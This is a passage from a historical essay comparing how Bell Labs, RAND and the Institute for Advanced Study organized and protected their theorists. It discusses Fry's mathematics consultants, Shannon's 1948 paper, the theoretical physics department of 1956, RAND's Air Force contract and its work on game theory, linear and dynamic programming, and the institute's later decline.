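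This protected the mathematicians from being assigned projects, but engineers could still interrupt them with any number of questions. Fry wrote that their function was no more specific than to help their associates, and that engineers could ask them for any sort of help. The project still belonged to the engineer, so after answering a question, a mathematician could go back to other work or pursue the general problem behind it. Members of the group did sometimes become responsible for a project, which Fry regarded as an undesirable necessity to be ended as soon as possible.

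Fry defended the rule as good for the company. He argued that a mathematician who takes on an urgent project is no longer available to everybody else, and that the company may have turned "a good mathematician into a poor engineer". This was a shrewd argument to put to executives, who had no particular reason to care about mathematics for its own sake. But it justified keeping the group only as long as the engineers found it useful.

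The consultants' most useful contribution was often to change the question. In a 1956 article quoted by Cook (2018) in *Mathematics in Industry*, Fry called "formulating problems, not solving them" the mathematician's indispensable function. An engineer who brings a difficult equation may have included effects that don't matter or left out one that does. Someone outside the project can often see this more easily, if the engineer is willing to explain the problem and the mathematician to listen. Fry therefore wanted recruits who were sociable, unselfish and able to express their thoughts in other people's language.

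He also defended keeping the mathematicians together in one department. He argued that they stimulated each other, that managers could match each question to the right person, and that a supervisor who knew mathematics could judge everyone by the same standard. As far as Fry knew in 1941, no other industry had organized its mathematicians this way. Most laboratories thought they had too few to group together and scattered them among their engineering departments.

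### The mathematicians under Fry and Bode

Fry had led mathematicians at Western Electric before Bell Labs existed. In 1941 he estimated that communications, electrical manufacturing, petroleum and aircraft companies together employed about 100 mathematicians, so his own group could not have been larger than that. By the summer of 1945 Hendrik Bode, who had joined the laboratories in 1926, was recruiting for the department. According to AIP, Bode rose from research mathematician to director of mathematics research, then to director of research in the physical sciences and finally to vice president. A consultant could evidently rise into senior management.

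Bode's best-known work shows what the company gained from generality. Long-distance calls needed many amplifiers in a row, and a vacuum tube's gain drifts as it ages. In 1927 the engineer Harold Black found that he could counter this drift by feeding a fraction β of the output back to oppose the input. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by A, the whole circuit multiplies it by A / (1 + Aβ). With A = 10,000 and β = 0.01, that comes to about 99. If A falls by half as the tube weakens, the result is still about 98.

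The returning signal takes time to travel around the loop, so at some frequencies it can arrive late enough to reinforce the input, and the amplifier then produces its own howl. Holbrook and Brown (1982), in *A History of Computing Research at Bell Laboratories (1937-1975)*, credit Bode with the mathematical methods that let engineers design these amplifiers to specified tolerances. The methods helped everyone who built an amplifier and later made amplifiers precise enough to use as computer parts.

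The consulting mathematicians could not always help. In 1928 a design department that had to do many calculations with complex numbers asked them for a better method, and they had none to suggest. In 1937 one of them, George Stibitz, sketched a calculator built from telephone relays. He knew both how much calculation the engineers needed and what relays could do. Bell Labs first built a smaller version for complex numbers, with 450 relays, which was in service from January 1940 until 1949. Engineers on three floors could use it, one at a time. Holbrook and Brown do not say that Stibitz was answering the 1928 request, but a group that had disbanded after each job would have been less likely to know that the engineers still had the problem.

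Mathematicians at Bell Labs worked on much more than information theory, the field that Claude Shannon founded. The communications sciences volume of AT&T Bell Laboratories' *A History of Engineering and Science in the Bell System* (1984) opens with a chapter on mathematics that covers filters, feedback, antennas, noise, telephone traffic and statistics. Information theory takes up about ten of the chapter's roughly ninety pages.

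### Claude Shannon and the paper of 1948

Shannon came to the company's notice through his work on relays, which it used. In 1937, as a student at MIT, he showed that engineers could design relay circuits with Boolean algebra, in which each variable is either true or false, just as a relay contact either passes current or does not. Two contacts in series pass current only if both close, which corresponds to "and". Two in parallel pass current if either closes, which corresponds to "or". A circuit for "(X and Y) or (X and Z)" needs four contacts, but the algebra reduces it to "X and (Y or Z)", which needs three. Holbrook and Brown say that this turned a difficult craft into something schools could teach as ordinary engineering. Shannon worked at Bell Labs in the summer of 1940, spent the following academic year at the IAS, and joined the Bell Labs mathematicians in 1941.

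The company was by then working for the military, and it assigned Shannon to fire control and cryptography. Fire control means aiming a gun at a moving target. An aircraft flying at 150 meters a second covers 3 kilometers in the 20 seconds that a shell might take to reach it, so the gun has to point to where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Bell Labs built an electrical computer to calculate this, the M-9 gun director, which two of Shannon's colleagues had conceived in 1940, before he joined. He worked with Bode and another mathematician, Ralph Blackman, on predicting an aircraft's path from tracking data full of errors. His work on cryptography included analyzing a system for secret telephone calls, and in 1945 he completed a classified report on the mathematical theory of cryptography.

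No engineer had asked for a general theory of communication. Shannon had been thinking about one since at least February 1939, when he described the idea in a letter to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had been his mentor at MIT. At Bell Labs he worked on it alongside his assigned work, and after the war the mathematics department let him spend time on it. The company tolerated this, though Gertner points out that nobody forced its managers to pay for such research and that other telephone companies did not fund it.

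Shannon seems to have worked out much of information theory at home in the evenings, and few of his colleagues had a clear idea of it before he published it in the company's technical journal in 1948. If a manager had asked him for a plan in 1943, it would have described his work on gun directors and ciphers and left out the theory.

The paper begins with a measure of information. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each symbol carries on average H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, but a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 because its results are mostly predictable. A good code can therefore record a thousand tosses of the second coin in about 470 binary digits. Shannon then proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, which is the rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as the designer likes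 and above which no code can. For a channel of bandwidth W with the most common kind of random noise, the capacity is W log₂(1 + S/N), where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a ratio of 1,000 can reliably carry at most about 30,000 bits a second.

Much of this is close to the assigned work. A gun director has to recover a target's path from noisy measurements, as a receiver has to recover a message from a noisy signal. The predictability of ordinary language helps a codebreaker, just as it helps a reader correct a misprint. Shannon later recalled that he had worked on communication and cryptography together from about 1941, and that each gave him ideas for the other.

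It is harder to say how much credit the arrangement deserves. Shannon brought the question with him, and he might have answered it at a university. Bell Labs gave him a salary, problems that turned out to be relevant, and colleagues who understood telephone engineering. The paper also built on 1920s work by two of the company's engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley. At the least, nobody stopped him, though a stricter manager could easily have done so, and with good reasons, in the middle of a war.

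### Why the physicists wanted their own department

The theoretical physicists had no department of their own until 1956. Conyers Herring interviewed with Bode in 1945 about joining the mathematicians, but he wanted to do physics, so he joined a physical electronics group instead. Other theorists worked in other groups, alongside experimenters and chemists.

In the interview *W. Conyers Herring* (Hoddeson, 1974), Herring remembered feeling free from the start to work on anything in solid-state physics, and never having to justify his work by its use to communications. He thought a sudden interest in gravitational waves might have caused trouble, though. He enjoyed helping colleagues who came to him with questions, and was frustrated when someone took up a lot of his time and he could not help.

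Philip Anderson, who arrived in 1949, had a much less comfortable time. In *Philip W. Anderson* (Kojevnikov, 1999), he recalled that Shockley, one of the two heads of his group, expected him to develop Shockley's own ideas about ferroelectrics, materials with a built-in electric polarization. Anderson did some of this work and decided the theory was too crude for useful calculation. He then turned to a problem in magnetism that another theorist, Charles Kittel, had suggested.

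Anderson learned much later that Shockley had tried to have him fired at the annual review. Kittel had persuaded Stanley Morgan, the group's other head, to defend him. An invitation to speak at a major physics meeting then made Anderson almost impossible to fire. He described the system as one where people could do what they liked, as long as it succeeded. Physics Today's *Philip Anderson virtuoso of condensed matter* also describes his frustration with Shockley's imperious manner, and says that he turned to Herring, Kittel and Gregory Wannier for guidance.

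Herring's and Anderson's accounts cover the same company in nearly the same years, but Herring was older, had an established reputation, and worked under a different manager. The contrast suggests that a theorist's freedom depended largely on the manager, which is weak protection even when most managers are good.

The theorists had much of the contact with each other that a department would have provided. Wannier started a regular tea for them, and Herring chose papers for a journal club that usually drew twenty or thirty people. But the theorists had no official right to choose their problems, and Anderson told Kojevnikov that they felt the laboratories judged them largely on their value as consultants. They also envied university physicists, who by then had grants and could travel when they liked.

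Departures gave the theorists leverage. John Bardeen, a co-inventor of the transistor, and Kittel both left in 1951. Anderson thought Bardeen left partly because of Shockley, partly to work on superconductivity and partly for more money. Other theorists had offers, and several whom Bell Labs hoped to hire went elsewhere. Some of the losses that Anderson dated before 1956 probably came later, since Wannier was still speaking at the journal club in 1957, according to Herring's records.

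In 1956 two senior managers, Addison White and William Baker, called in the remaining theorists and asked what they wanted. They asked for freedom to choose their problems, money to travel and the right to appoint postdoctoral researchers. Most of these requests came from Harold Lewis, who then left Bell Labs too. The managers agreed to them. The theorists would still advise experimenters, but their standing would depend on the quality of their theoretical physics.

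Herring, the department's first head, remembered it less dramatically. He told Hoddeson that managers had discussed giving theoretical physics more prominence and that he had seemed the most suitable person to lead it. Both versions may be true, because managers afraid of losing their best theorists would naturally discuss giving them more prominence.

As head, Herring worried about whether the theorists were still close enough to the experimenters, so he counted the theorists' recent papers. About a third were joint work with experimenters, about a third were theory that grew out of experiments at the laboratories, and the rest were theory with no connection to any particular experimenter. The count shows that the theorists kept working with experimenters while in a separate department, though it doesn't measure how good the papers were.

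Having experimenters nearby was a large part of the attraction for theorists. Experimenters at Bell Labs had equipment that no grant tied to one purpose, and they had no graduate students to keep busy. Anderson recalled that colleagues who heard of a new design for a maser, a microwave device that preceded the laser, had one working in three weeks. A theorist with a good idea could sometimes see it tested the next day.

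AIP's *P. W. Anderson* records that Anderson chaired the new department from 1959 to 1961. The department filled with visitors in its first two years, and other parts of the laboratories copied its use of postdoctoral researchers. However, Anderson told Kojevnikov that Bell Labs could not do particle physics, which needed huge collaborations, and that its overheads were too high for the large groups common in molecular biology.

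### Merit, and who never got in

Fry thought that a mathematician should not have to argue for his own value. He wrote that heavy use of progress reports led people to promote themselves, which bred jealousy among colleagues. He also thought it unjust to pay mathematicians according to how much money their advice had saved, because the commercial value of a piece of theory had almost nothing to do with its difficulty. He wanted raises to depend on the number, type and satisfaction of the engineers who came for help. Most of what management knew about the group came from the thanks of these engineers, who tended to praise one mathematician at a time, and Fry tried to keep salaries from depending on who was popular at the moment.

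That is a sensible way to judge a consultant, but it could easily have undervalued Shannon, whose most important work had no clients. It helped that the group's supervisor was a mathematician who could judge the work himself.

The scientific staff as a whole went through a more competitive process. Noll writes that in the 1960s, the department heads of a division met every year to rank all their staff in a single list, which they divided into eight bands. A separate review compared each person's salary with the ranking and corrected part of any mismatch. The heads favored their own people and sometimes let personal quarrels affect the rankings, but the director, who usually knew the work, made the final decision. A theorist with a hostile department head was in a poor position under this system, but after 1956 the physicists had a theorist to speak for them.

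This protection helped only people the company would hire. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that Bell Labs and Columbia University both rejected Richard Feynman, citing quotas on Jews. The account gives no date and cites no letter, so it does not establish how Bell Labs applied its quota or for how long. It also reports that about two-thirds of T Division's leaders in May 1945, including Feynman, were Jewish. If Bell Labs did limit how many Jews it hired, it was turning away a large part of the period's best theoretical talent.

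Fry's advice on hiring would not have corrected this. He told employers to trust their own judgment of an applicant's personality and to refuse anyone boastful, "pushing" or querulous, which left interviewers plenty of room for prejudice. Women were rare too. The first woman on AIP's list of physicists at the laboratories is Esther Conwell, who stayed only from 1951 to 1952, though the list omits Elizabeth Wood, who taught Anderson crystallography when he arrived.

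### After the breakup

The federal government brought an antitrust case against AT&T in 1974, and the Bell System ended on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. Seven new regional companies took over local telephone service and jointly owned their own research organization. Noll calls AT&T's decision to keep manufacturing and give up its profitable local companies perhaps the biggest strategic blunder of all time. The split left the theorists with the businesses that now had to compete, without the steadier income from local service.

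The damage was not immediate. A few years after the breakup, Noll studied its effects for the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research. He found that research and development was still well funded and well staffed across the successor laboratories combined, though he worried about the future. In 1996 AT&T split off its equipment business as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs, while AT&T kept a smaller laboratory. The French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006, and within two years the merged firm was telling its researchers to address the needs of the parent company. Bell Labs now belongs to Nokia. Gertner describes how its staff, budget and range of work steadily shrank.

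The decline owed more to a change in who would benefit from research than to its cost, which had been only about 0.3 percent of the old system's revenue. While AT&T owned nearly the whole network, it could expect to use any general result somewhere. Lucent sold equipment to companies that could buy from its rivals, and those rivals could read the same papers. If Lucent paid for theory with no set date of return, the whole industry benefited, and Lucent gained an advantage only when the results happened to fit something it was about to sell.

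The theorists had no source of funding besides the company. Anderson remembered the absence of grant applications as one of the great pleasures of Bell Labs, since a researcher who needed equipment just asked the boss. Scientists there did not apply for outside grants until much later, and the laboratories had no endowment to carry them through a change of owner. The managers who made the promises of 1956 wanted to keep a theory group, and their company could easily afford one, but those promises did not bind later owners. The theorists could apply pressure only by threatening to leave, which was little use against an owner that wanted to spend less.

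## An independent contractor with one military patron at RAND

The theorists at Bell Labs depended on a company whose owners could change its business. A nonprofit corporation that does only research has no product to protect and no shareholders who might sell it. If one patron pays for its work under a broad contract, its theorists can see the patron's secrets without taking orders from the patron, and its managers can plan years ahead.

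The patron benefits from this independence too. Air Force officers comparing bombers with missiles have careers that depend on bombers, and a manufacturer wants to sell its own products. Researchers in a separate corporation have less to lose by giving an unwelcome answer. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* describes a study that the Air Force commissioned to show that the Navy's Polaris missiles were inferior to its own bombers for delivering nuclear weapons, but in which RAND's researchers concluded that Polaris was better.

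In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose new overseas bases for its bombers. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), an anniversary volume of staff essays, the Air Force expected a list of bases suited to an American first strike. A team under Albert Wohlstetter instead studied how many bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack and be able to retaliate. It concluded that the Air Force should protect or abandon many of its overseas bases. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers and had helped set up RAND, resisted. Prasad and Schneider write that Wohlstetter went around him to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and eventually won. An officer on LeMay's own staff could hardly have gone around him that way.

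Neither study came from a theory group. But the mathematicians worked under the same contract and were equally independent of the Air Force, and what they did with that independence is a better test of whether the arrangement suits theorists. An obvious objection to the arrangement is that a contractor with only one customer has a strong reason to please that customer.

### From Douglas Aircraft to a separate corporation

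General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped him during the war. In October 1945 he met Edward Bowles of MIT and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company: its president Donald Douglas, its chief engineer Arthur Raymond, and Franklin Collbohm, who later became RAND's president. Hounshell (1997) writes in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* that the project they planned was operating as a separate division of Douglas by March 1946. Prasad and Schneider put the initial funding at $10 million, which Arnold and LeMay drew from unspent war funds.

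The project began with an urgent request from LeMay, who knew that the Navy was studying satellites and asked for a report within three weeks. RAND's engineers wrote 324 pages on how to build and launch a satellite, and delivered them two days before the Navy's report was ready. A broad contract evidently did not prevent urgent requests, even in the first few months.

RAND soon proved a poor fit for Douglas, whose managers thought the company's privileged access to Air Force planning would look like a conflict of interest and lose it aircraft orders. The researchers were also uncomfortable in a company organized around products. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the Air Force's chief of staff approved the separation in February 1948, the new nonprofit corporation was formed on 14 May, and the contract moved to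 it on 1 November.

The Ford Foundation supplied capital, which a research contract could not easily provide. Hounshell describes a large interest-free loan and a promise to back RAND's borrowing from commercial lenders, while Prasad and Schneider call Ford's money a grant. RAND could then put up its own building in Santa Monica, which made the corporation look permanent. But Ford's money was not an endowment, and RAND still needed the Air Force to pay its researchers every year.

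The contract was unusually broad. Hounshell quotes its description of Project RAND as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would give the Air Force "independent objective analyses". This wording specifies no weapon, report or date. It must come from a version later than the first contract, because the Air Force did not become a separate service until 1947. According to the anniversary volume, the founders wanted RAND to cover nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, with special emphasis on long-term questions, and to choose its own subjects as far as possible.

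### What the managers could refuse

Because the Air Force contract did not pay RAND by the task, its managers could refuse a request that would have interrupted better work, or decline to promise a result by a certain date, and still have money for salaries. Department heads decided how to spend their budgets and whom to hire. According to Prasad and Schneider, work for the Air Force took up 56 percent of RAND's effort in the 1950s and work for other sponsors 7 percent, which left more than a third for research on RAND's own agenda. This is compatible with Rescher's estimate that a quarter of the early research had little military relevance, since researchers could choose subjects that were also useful to the Air Force.

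The managers could also stop a line of work that was failing. By 1951 RAND had finished two very large studies of air warfare, and both were disappointing. Hounshell quotes an internal document that recommended doing no more broad studies of air defense and switching to smaller problems where the gains might be large. A company that sold such studies one at a time would have lost sales by following this advice.

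None of this freed RAND from its patron's interests, as Ed Barlow found when he asked for problems from outside the Air Force.

### The mathematicians under John Williams

RAND's mathematicians came out of the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel. Toward the end of the war, its director, Warren Weaver, hoped to create a general science of warfare based on "military worth", a measure of how much any weapon or tactic contributed to winning. Three of his former staff, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, joined a section at RAND that took up this aim.

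In December 1946 Williams and Helmer met several consultants to decide what the section should study. The Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons available and their physical effects, because he expected results to become less reliable with each step away from it. Helmer wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty. The group chose something closer to Helmer's program, and Hounshell credits this choice with some of RAND's most outstanding research. The later failure of the large studies showed that Wilks was partly right.

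Disagreements soon split the section into departments for mathematics, economics and social science. Williams ran the mathematics department with help from Ted Harris and Ed Quade. In the first half of 1949 it received 12 percent of RAND's research budget, compared with 29 percent for missiles, 20 for electronics and 13 for aircraft. Roberto (2015), in *The Decline of Creativity in Innovative Organizations*, reports that RAND as a whole had 225 employees and a budget of $3.5 million in 1948. If the mathematicians had 12 percent of both, there were about 27 of them, costing $420,000 a year. This rough estimate suggests a group about the size of T Division at its start. Brown estimated that the department had about 70 people in 1967.

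Williams recruited young people, and in 1950 the average age of RAND's staff was under 30. He also persuaded LeMay that the project needed economists and other social scientists, and organized a conference in New York in September 1947 to find them. The mathematics department hired an anthropologist. According to Prasad and Schneider, a group of mathematicians modeling how drugs flow through the bloodstream found a way to solve certain differential equations, which later helped to calculate the paths of long-range missiles.

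RAND hired consultants and summer visitors who would not have left their universities to work there full time. It paid John von Neumann, who was already famous, $200 a month for a small part of his attention. For less established people, a summer at RAND let both sides see whether they suited each other. Richard Bellman spent a couple of summers as a consultant before he gave up a tenured post at Stanford to join full time in September 1952.

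The economist Kenneth Arrow came for the summer of 1948, still looking for a dissertation subject. Helmer told Arrow that he was uneasy about applying game theory to countries. The theory assumes that each player has consistent preferences, but a country consists of many people who disagree. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces no consistent ranking, even though each group has one.

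Arrow set out to write a short explanation for Helmer and ended up proving that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. His RAND memorandum of July 1949 also served as his dissertation, and in 1951 it became a book, later singled out in his Nobel Prize citation. No Air Force officer would have ordered the proof, but the question came from Helmer's attempt to apply game theory to the United States and the Soviet Union.

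### Open publication and secret work

Many of the mathematicians published as much as university professors. By 1962 Bellman had written about 75 unclassified research memoranda and 250 papers, most of which appeared in the open literature. George Dantzig, who joined the staff in 1952, wrote more than 70 memoranda and papers at RAND and published almost 50 of them. Hounshell argues that open publication kept standards high, because researchers wanted to publish in their own disciplines. It also meant that people who neither worked at RAND nor depended on the Air Force judged the mathematicians' work, a protection that the theorists at Los Alamos did not have during the war.

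They worked beside colleagues whose reports were secret. American Heritage describes a guard in the lobby, doors that opened only for people with a special pass, a top-secret section in the library, and offices with blackboards full of equations. Access to secrets was valuable to RAND's researchers. In early 1954 Bruno Augenstein, of the Electronics Department, had seen data suggesting that hydrogen bombs would be smaller and more powerful than anyone had expected. Long-range missiles were then too inaccurate to be attractive. But the distance at which a bomb's blast destroys a building grows roughly as the cube root of its power, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys buildings at about ten times the distance. Augenstein concluded that a missile could miss by a wide margin and still be useful, and his report influenced the committee that recommended building one.

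Access to secrets also brought controls from outside RAND. RAND could hire whom it liked, but the government decided who could see classified work. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled nuclear research, became the main funder of RAND's Nuclear Physics Department in the 1950s, and the commission's security rules eventually isolated the department from everyone else in the building. Bellman had severe trouble keeping his clearance, and some of his colleagues shunned him during that time. Hounshell could not tell from Bellman's autobiography whether they suspected him of being a communist or had heard that he had given the FBI the names of communists he knew.

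### A building for chance meetings

On 26 December 1950 Williams sent the staff a memorandum about the new headquarters. He wrote that RAND was an attempt to use mixed teams and that its building should help. He wanted it to be easy to get from one office to another, and he wrote that the layout "should even promote chance meetings of people". He did not believe that formal calls alone were enough for two people to develop a new idea.

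Williams treated the floor plan as a mathematical problem. According to INFORMS's *Non-Academic Institutions*, he compared lattices of corridors around open courtyards by calculating the average walking distance between two points as a share of total corridor length. That share is one third for a single straight corridor and one quarter for a closed loop. Williams put it at 12 percent for the lattice that RAND eventually had, with five corridors in one direction and three in the other. With 1,000 meters of corridor, two people would be 120 meters apart on average, compared with 333 meters in a single straight corridor.

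H. Roy Kelley was the building's architect, and RAND overstates Williams's part when it says in a short note that he designed it. The architectural historian Michael Kubo, whom INFORMS quotes, found that Kelley clearly used Williams's system but showed no interest in the reasons for it, and that the building largely did what Williams wanted, at least in the early days. Nobody measured how many ideas came from people meeting in the corridors. Rescher's rules about open doors and regular hours may have done as much as the lattice, because a short walk between offices only helps if both people are at work.

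### What began at RAND and what came from elsewhere

RAND's mathematicians brought in some of the methods that made it famous, though people often credit RAND with inventing them all. The table, based on the accounts by Hounshell and INFORMS, separates what the mathematicians brought in from what they added.

| Subject | From elsewhere | Added at RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944 | Much of the theory's development between 1946 and 1962 |
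| Linear programming | The simplex method, from the Air Force's own planning staff | New versions of the method and most of the early computer programs |
| Dynamic programming | Little | The general theory, mainly by Bellman |
| Monte Carlo methods | The basic method | Better random numbers and ways to manage with fewer trials |
| Network flows | Little | The first unified treatment, by Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson |

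Game theory attracted RAND because it seemed to fit the Cold War. Suppose an attacker can bomb one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, and the defender can protect only one of them. Bombing a protected target gains nothing. An attacker who always chose the more valuable target would find it protected. The attacker's best plan is to choose at random and attack the valuable target only a quarter of the time, which gains 0.75 on average whatever the defender does. The defender's best plan is to protect the valuable target three quarters of the time, which limits the attacker's average gain to 0.75.

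This works because there are two players, one move, and a gain for one side that exactly equals the other side's loss. Nuclear war did not fit these conditions, though a single nuclear exchange looked similar at first. Both sides could lose, more than two countries might take part, and governments can learn from earlier moves or act irrationally. RAND's theorists could not find a usable way to express all of this mathematically. Charles Hitch, who headed the economists, said that "for our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing". The mathematics had not given the Air Force a science of war, though it was still good and other people found uses for it.

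Dantzig, the inventor of linear programming, brought it to RAND. Between 1947 and 1952, he and others developed the simplex method at the Pentagon in an Air Force program called Project SCOOP. Hounshell notes that Dantzig was also a RAND consultant and that his paper on the method remained classified until 1951.

The simplex method finds the best plan when returns and resource use are both proportional to the amount of each activity. Suppose an airlift has 40 crews and 60 units of fuel. A large aircraft carries 3 tons and burns 2 units, a small one carries 2 tons and burns 1, and each needs one crew. On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area, and at least one corner is as good as any other plan. The method starts at a corner and moves to a better neighboring one until no neighbor is better. Here it can go from no aircraft to 30 large ones, which carry 90 tons, and then to 20 of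 each, which carry 100 tons. Both neighbors of that corner are worse, so 100 tons is the maximum.

A problem with two kinds of aircraft can be solved by drawing a graph. With 50 kinds and 50 limits, there can be around 10²⁹ candidate corners, but the simplex method usually has to check very few of them. INFORMS calls RAND the world center of linear programming for the decade after Dantzig arrived. RAND wrote most of the early computer programs for it, including a package for its own JOHNNIAC computer that was used for ten years.

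Dynamic programming is the best example of a theory developed at RAND itself. The example from Brown at the beginning had no uncertainty, but Bellman's method also handles decisions whose results depend on chance. Suppose a supply officer has a surplus engine to sell and will get three offers, each equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100. The officer must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The solution starts with the last offer, which is worth $50 on average, so the officer should accept the second only if it is above $50. With two offers left, the engine is therefore worth ½ × $75 + ½ × $50 = $62.50, and the officer should accept the first offer only if it is above that. In general, if Vₙ is the value with n offers left and X is the next offer, Vₙ is the average of the larger of X and Vₙ₋₁.

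According to INFORMS, part of the demand for this theory came from Paxson's large study of strategic bombing, because the study had to examine how components such as decoys affected the whole force. RAND built the JOHNNIAC partly because that study needed more computing than anyone could then supply. The study failed, but through it the mathematicians encountered a class of problems that existing methods could not solve.

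RAND's work on Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability by running many random trials, started from the same kind of need. Estimating a 1 percent chance to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10,000 trials, and halving the error takes four times as many. RAND's mathematicians developed ways to get the same precision from fewer trials, for example by making rare events happen more often in the trials and correcting for it afterwards. Ford and Fulkerson's work on networks took longer to have a military use. They proved that the most traffic a network can carry from one point to another equals the smallest total capacity an opponent would have to destroy to separate the two points. By 1969 other RAND researchers had used their algorithm to plan attacks on supply routes in Vietnam.

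### How dynamic programming got its name

In his autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane*, Bellman said he chose the name "dynamic programming" to hide what he was doing. He was at RAND in the autumn of 1950 and needed a title for his work on decisions made in stages. By his account, the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, hated the word "research" and would probably have liked "mathematical" even less. RAND worked for the Air Force, which answered to Wilson. "Programming" sounded like military planning, and "dynamic" suggested change over time and was hard to use as an insult. Bellman thought even a congressman could not object to the name.

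The dates do not fit, because Bellman was using the name before Wilson took office. Wilson became secretary of defense in January 1953, and George Marshall held the post in the autumn of 1950. Bellman had already published a paper with the new name in its title in 1952. He may have correctly remembered a general worry about Washington but attached the wrong man to it. The control theorist Harold Kushner recalled Bellman telling him something different, that he had wanted to outdo Dantzig's linear programming by adding "dynamic". Bellman could have had both motives.

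If Bellman did want to disguise his work, he hid it only from people who read no further than the title, since his papers were openly mathematical and appeared in journals anyone could buy. His managers plainly knew what he was doing, and the story suggests that he trusted them more than he did the officials above the Air Force.

### Independence or a shared purpose

Historians explain RAND's productivity in different ways, and Hounshell attributes much of it to RAND's independence. He traces that independence to the years just after World War II, when scientists could point to their wartime successes and ask for money without close control. He sees it as compatible with a military purpose. Many researchers believed they were helping to save the human race, and he writes that the more fervent they became, the more fiercely they defended their independence. He also thinks the Cold War shaped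 which problems they chose and what they assumed about them.

In *The Flaring of Intellectual Outliers*, Augier, March and Marshall (2015) used archives and interviews to identify five conditions: a belief that fundamental research leads to practical ideas, an optimistic sense of urgency, a welcome for ambitious rebels, hiring through intellectual friendships, and a mixture of people whose ideas could combine. They don't list independence from the patron as a separate condition, and they put more emphasis on whom RAND hired and how those people felt about their work. March and Marshall had both worked with RAND, which gave them good access to the people involved and perhaps some fondness for them.

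Hounshell's account of the failed bombing study and of RAND's move into social policy relies on David Jardini's dissertation, which he later developed into the book *Thinking Through the Cold War*. The study's failure makes it harder to credit a group's success to shared purpose alone. Paxson's team had a purpose as urgent as anyone's and finished its work just after the first Soviet atomic test, but its answer was poor.

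In the anniversary volume, Carl Builder, a defense analyst at RAND for 27 years, wrote that people with radical ideas often faced attacks from specialist colleagues and worried managers before they reached the Air Force. He thought RAND's reputation owed more to these people's courage than to its research environment. His view is a useful corrective to the volume's introduction, which gives most of the credit to trust between RAND and the Air Force.

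The Cold War made game theory attractive at RAND, and the broad contract let managers keep funding it after its value to the Air Force had become doubtful.

### Systems analysis and the break with the Air Force

Systems analysis, the comparison of whole military systems by cost and effect, was the core of RAND's work from the beginning, and the mathematicians supplied many of its tools. Paxson's bombing study compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find which would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. It recommended large numbers of cheap aircraft with old technology. Hounshell points out that the study ignored how little nuclear material the United States had. If the enemy shot down half of the cheap aircraft, half of the scarce bombs they carried would be lost too.

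RAND's staff called this the specification problem. An analyst can calculate the best plan only after deciding what "best" means, and better algorithms could not settle that. Hitch and his economists had more success with narrower questions, and their department became more influential than the mathematicians.

Success also made RAND larger. By 1962, according to Roberto, it had 1,100 employees and a budget of more than $20 million. March told Lee (2015) that the self-confidence and growth that follow success tend to erode creativity. Taking on more clients contributed to this at RAND. The Air Force's share of outside funding fell from 95 percent at the start to 68 percent in 1959, and Prasad and Schneider write that each new client had its own standards and less patience with RAND's informal habits.

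The Air Force froze RAND's budget in 1959, the year a RAND study questioned its B-70 bomber. Prasad and Schneider presume that the Air Force's shrinking budget and its disputes with RAND both contributed to the freeze. In 1961 Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and hired a number of RAND's researchers. They brought budgeting methods that the Air Force had rejected, and McNamara's office began to pay for RAND studies that often contradicted Air Force policy. The Air Force felt that the contractor it had created was now helping its superiors overrule it.

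Congress was also pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside advisers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) defended nonprofit contractors, arguing that they combined managerial skill with objectivity. But Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, tried to bring RAND under tighter control. Collbohm refused to compromise, and in April 1962 he told Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Golden reported that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

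Collbohm could make this threat because the Air Force had come to depend on RAND's work. The threat succeeded at the time, but it also gave the Air Force a good reason to depend on RAND less. In the following years, Hounshell writes, the Air Force committed to building up its own systems analysis. RAND's trustees decided in July 1966 to move into social policy, which Collbohm had opposed, and he left the presidency in 1967. By 1972 almost half of RAND's projects were in social science.

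The mathematicians left gradually, including the game theorists Lloyd Shapley, J. C. C. McKinsey and Melvin Dresher, and Bellman, who left after thirteen years. Hounshell does not give a common reason, but he notes that RAND had modeled its departments on university disciplines, which made it easy for researchers to move between RAND and universities. Open publication also made moving easier, since a mathematician with a long list of papers could find a university post without explaining any secret work. According to Prasad and Schneider, RAND's research in applied mathematics dwindled from the 1970s and stopped in the 1990s.

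## A separate institute without duties at Princeton

The theorists at Bell Labs and RAND lost support when the organizations that paid them changed direction. An institute with its own endowment avoids that risk, and if it has no product and no client, nobody there will need an urgent calculation. Abraham Flexner, an educator whose 1910 report had changed American medical schools, was the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) and made the best-known case for this arrangement.

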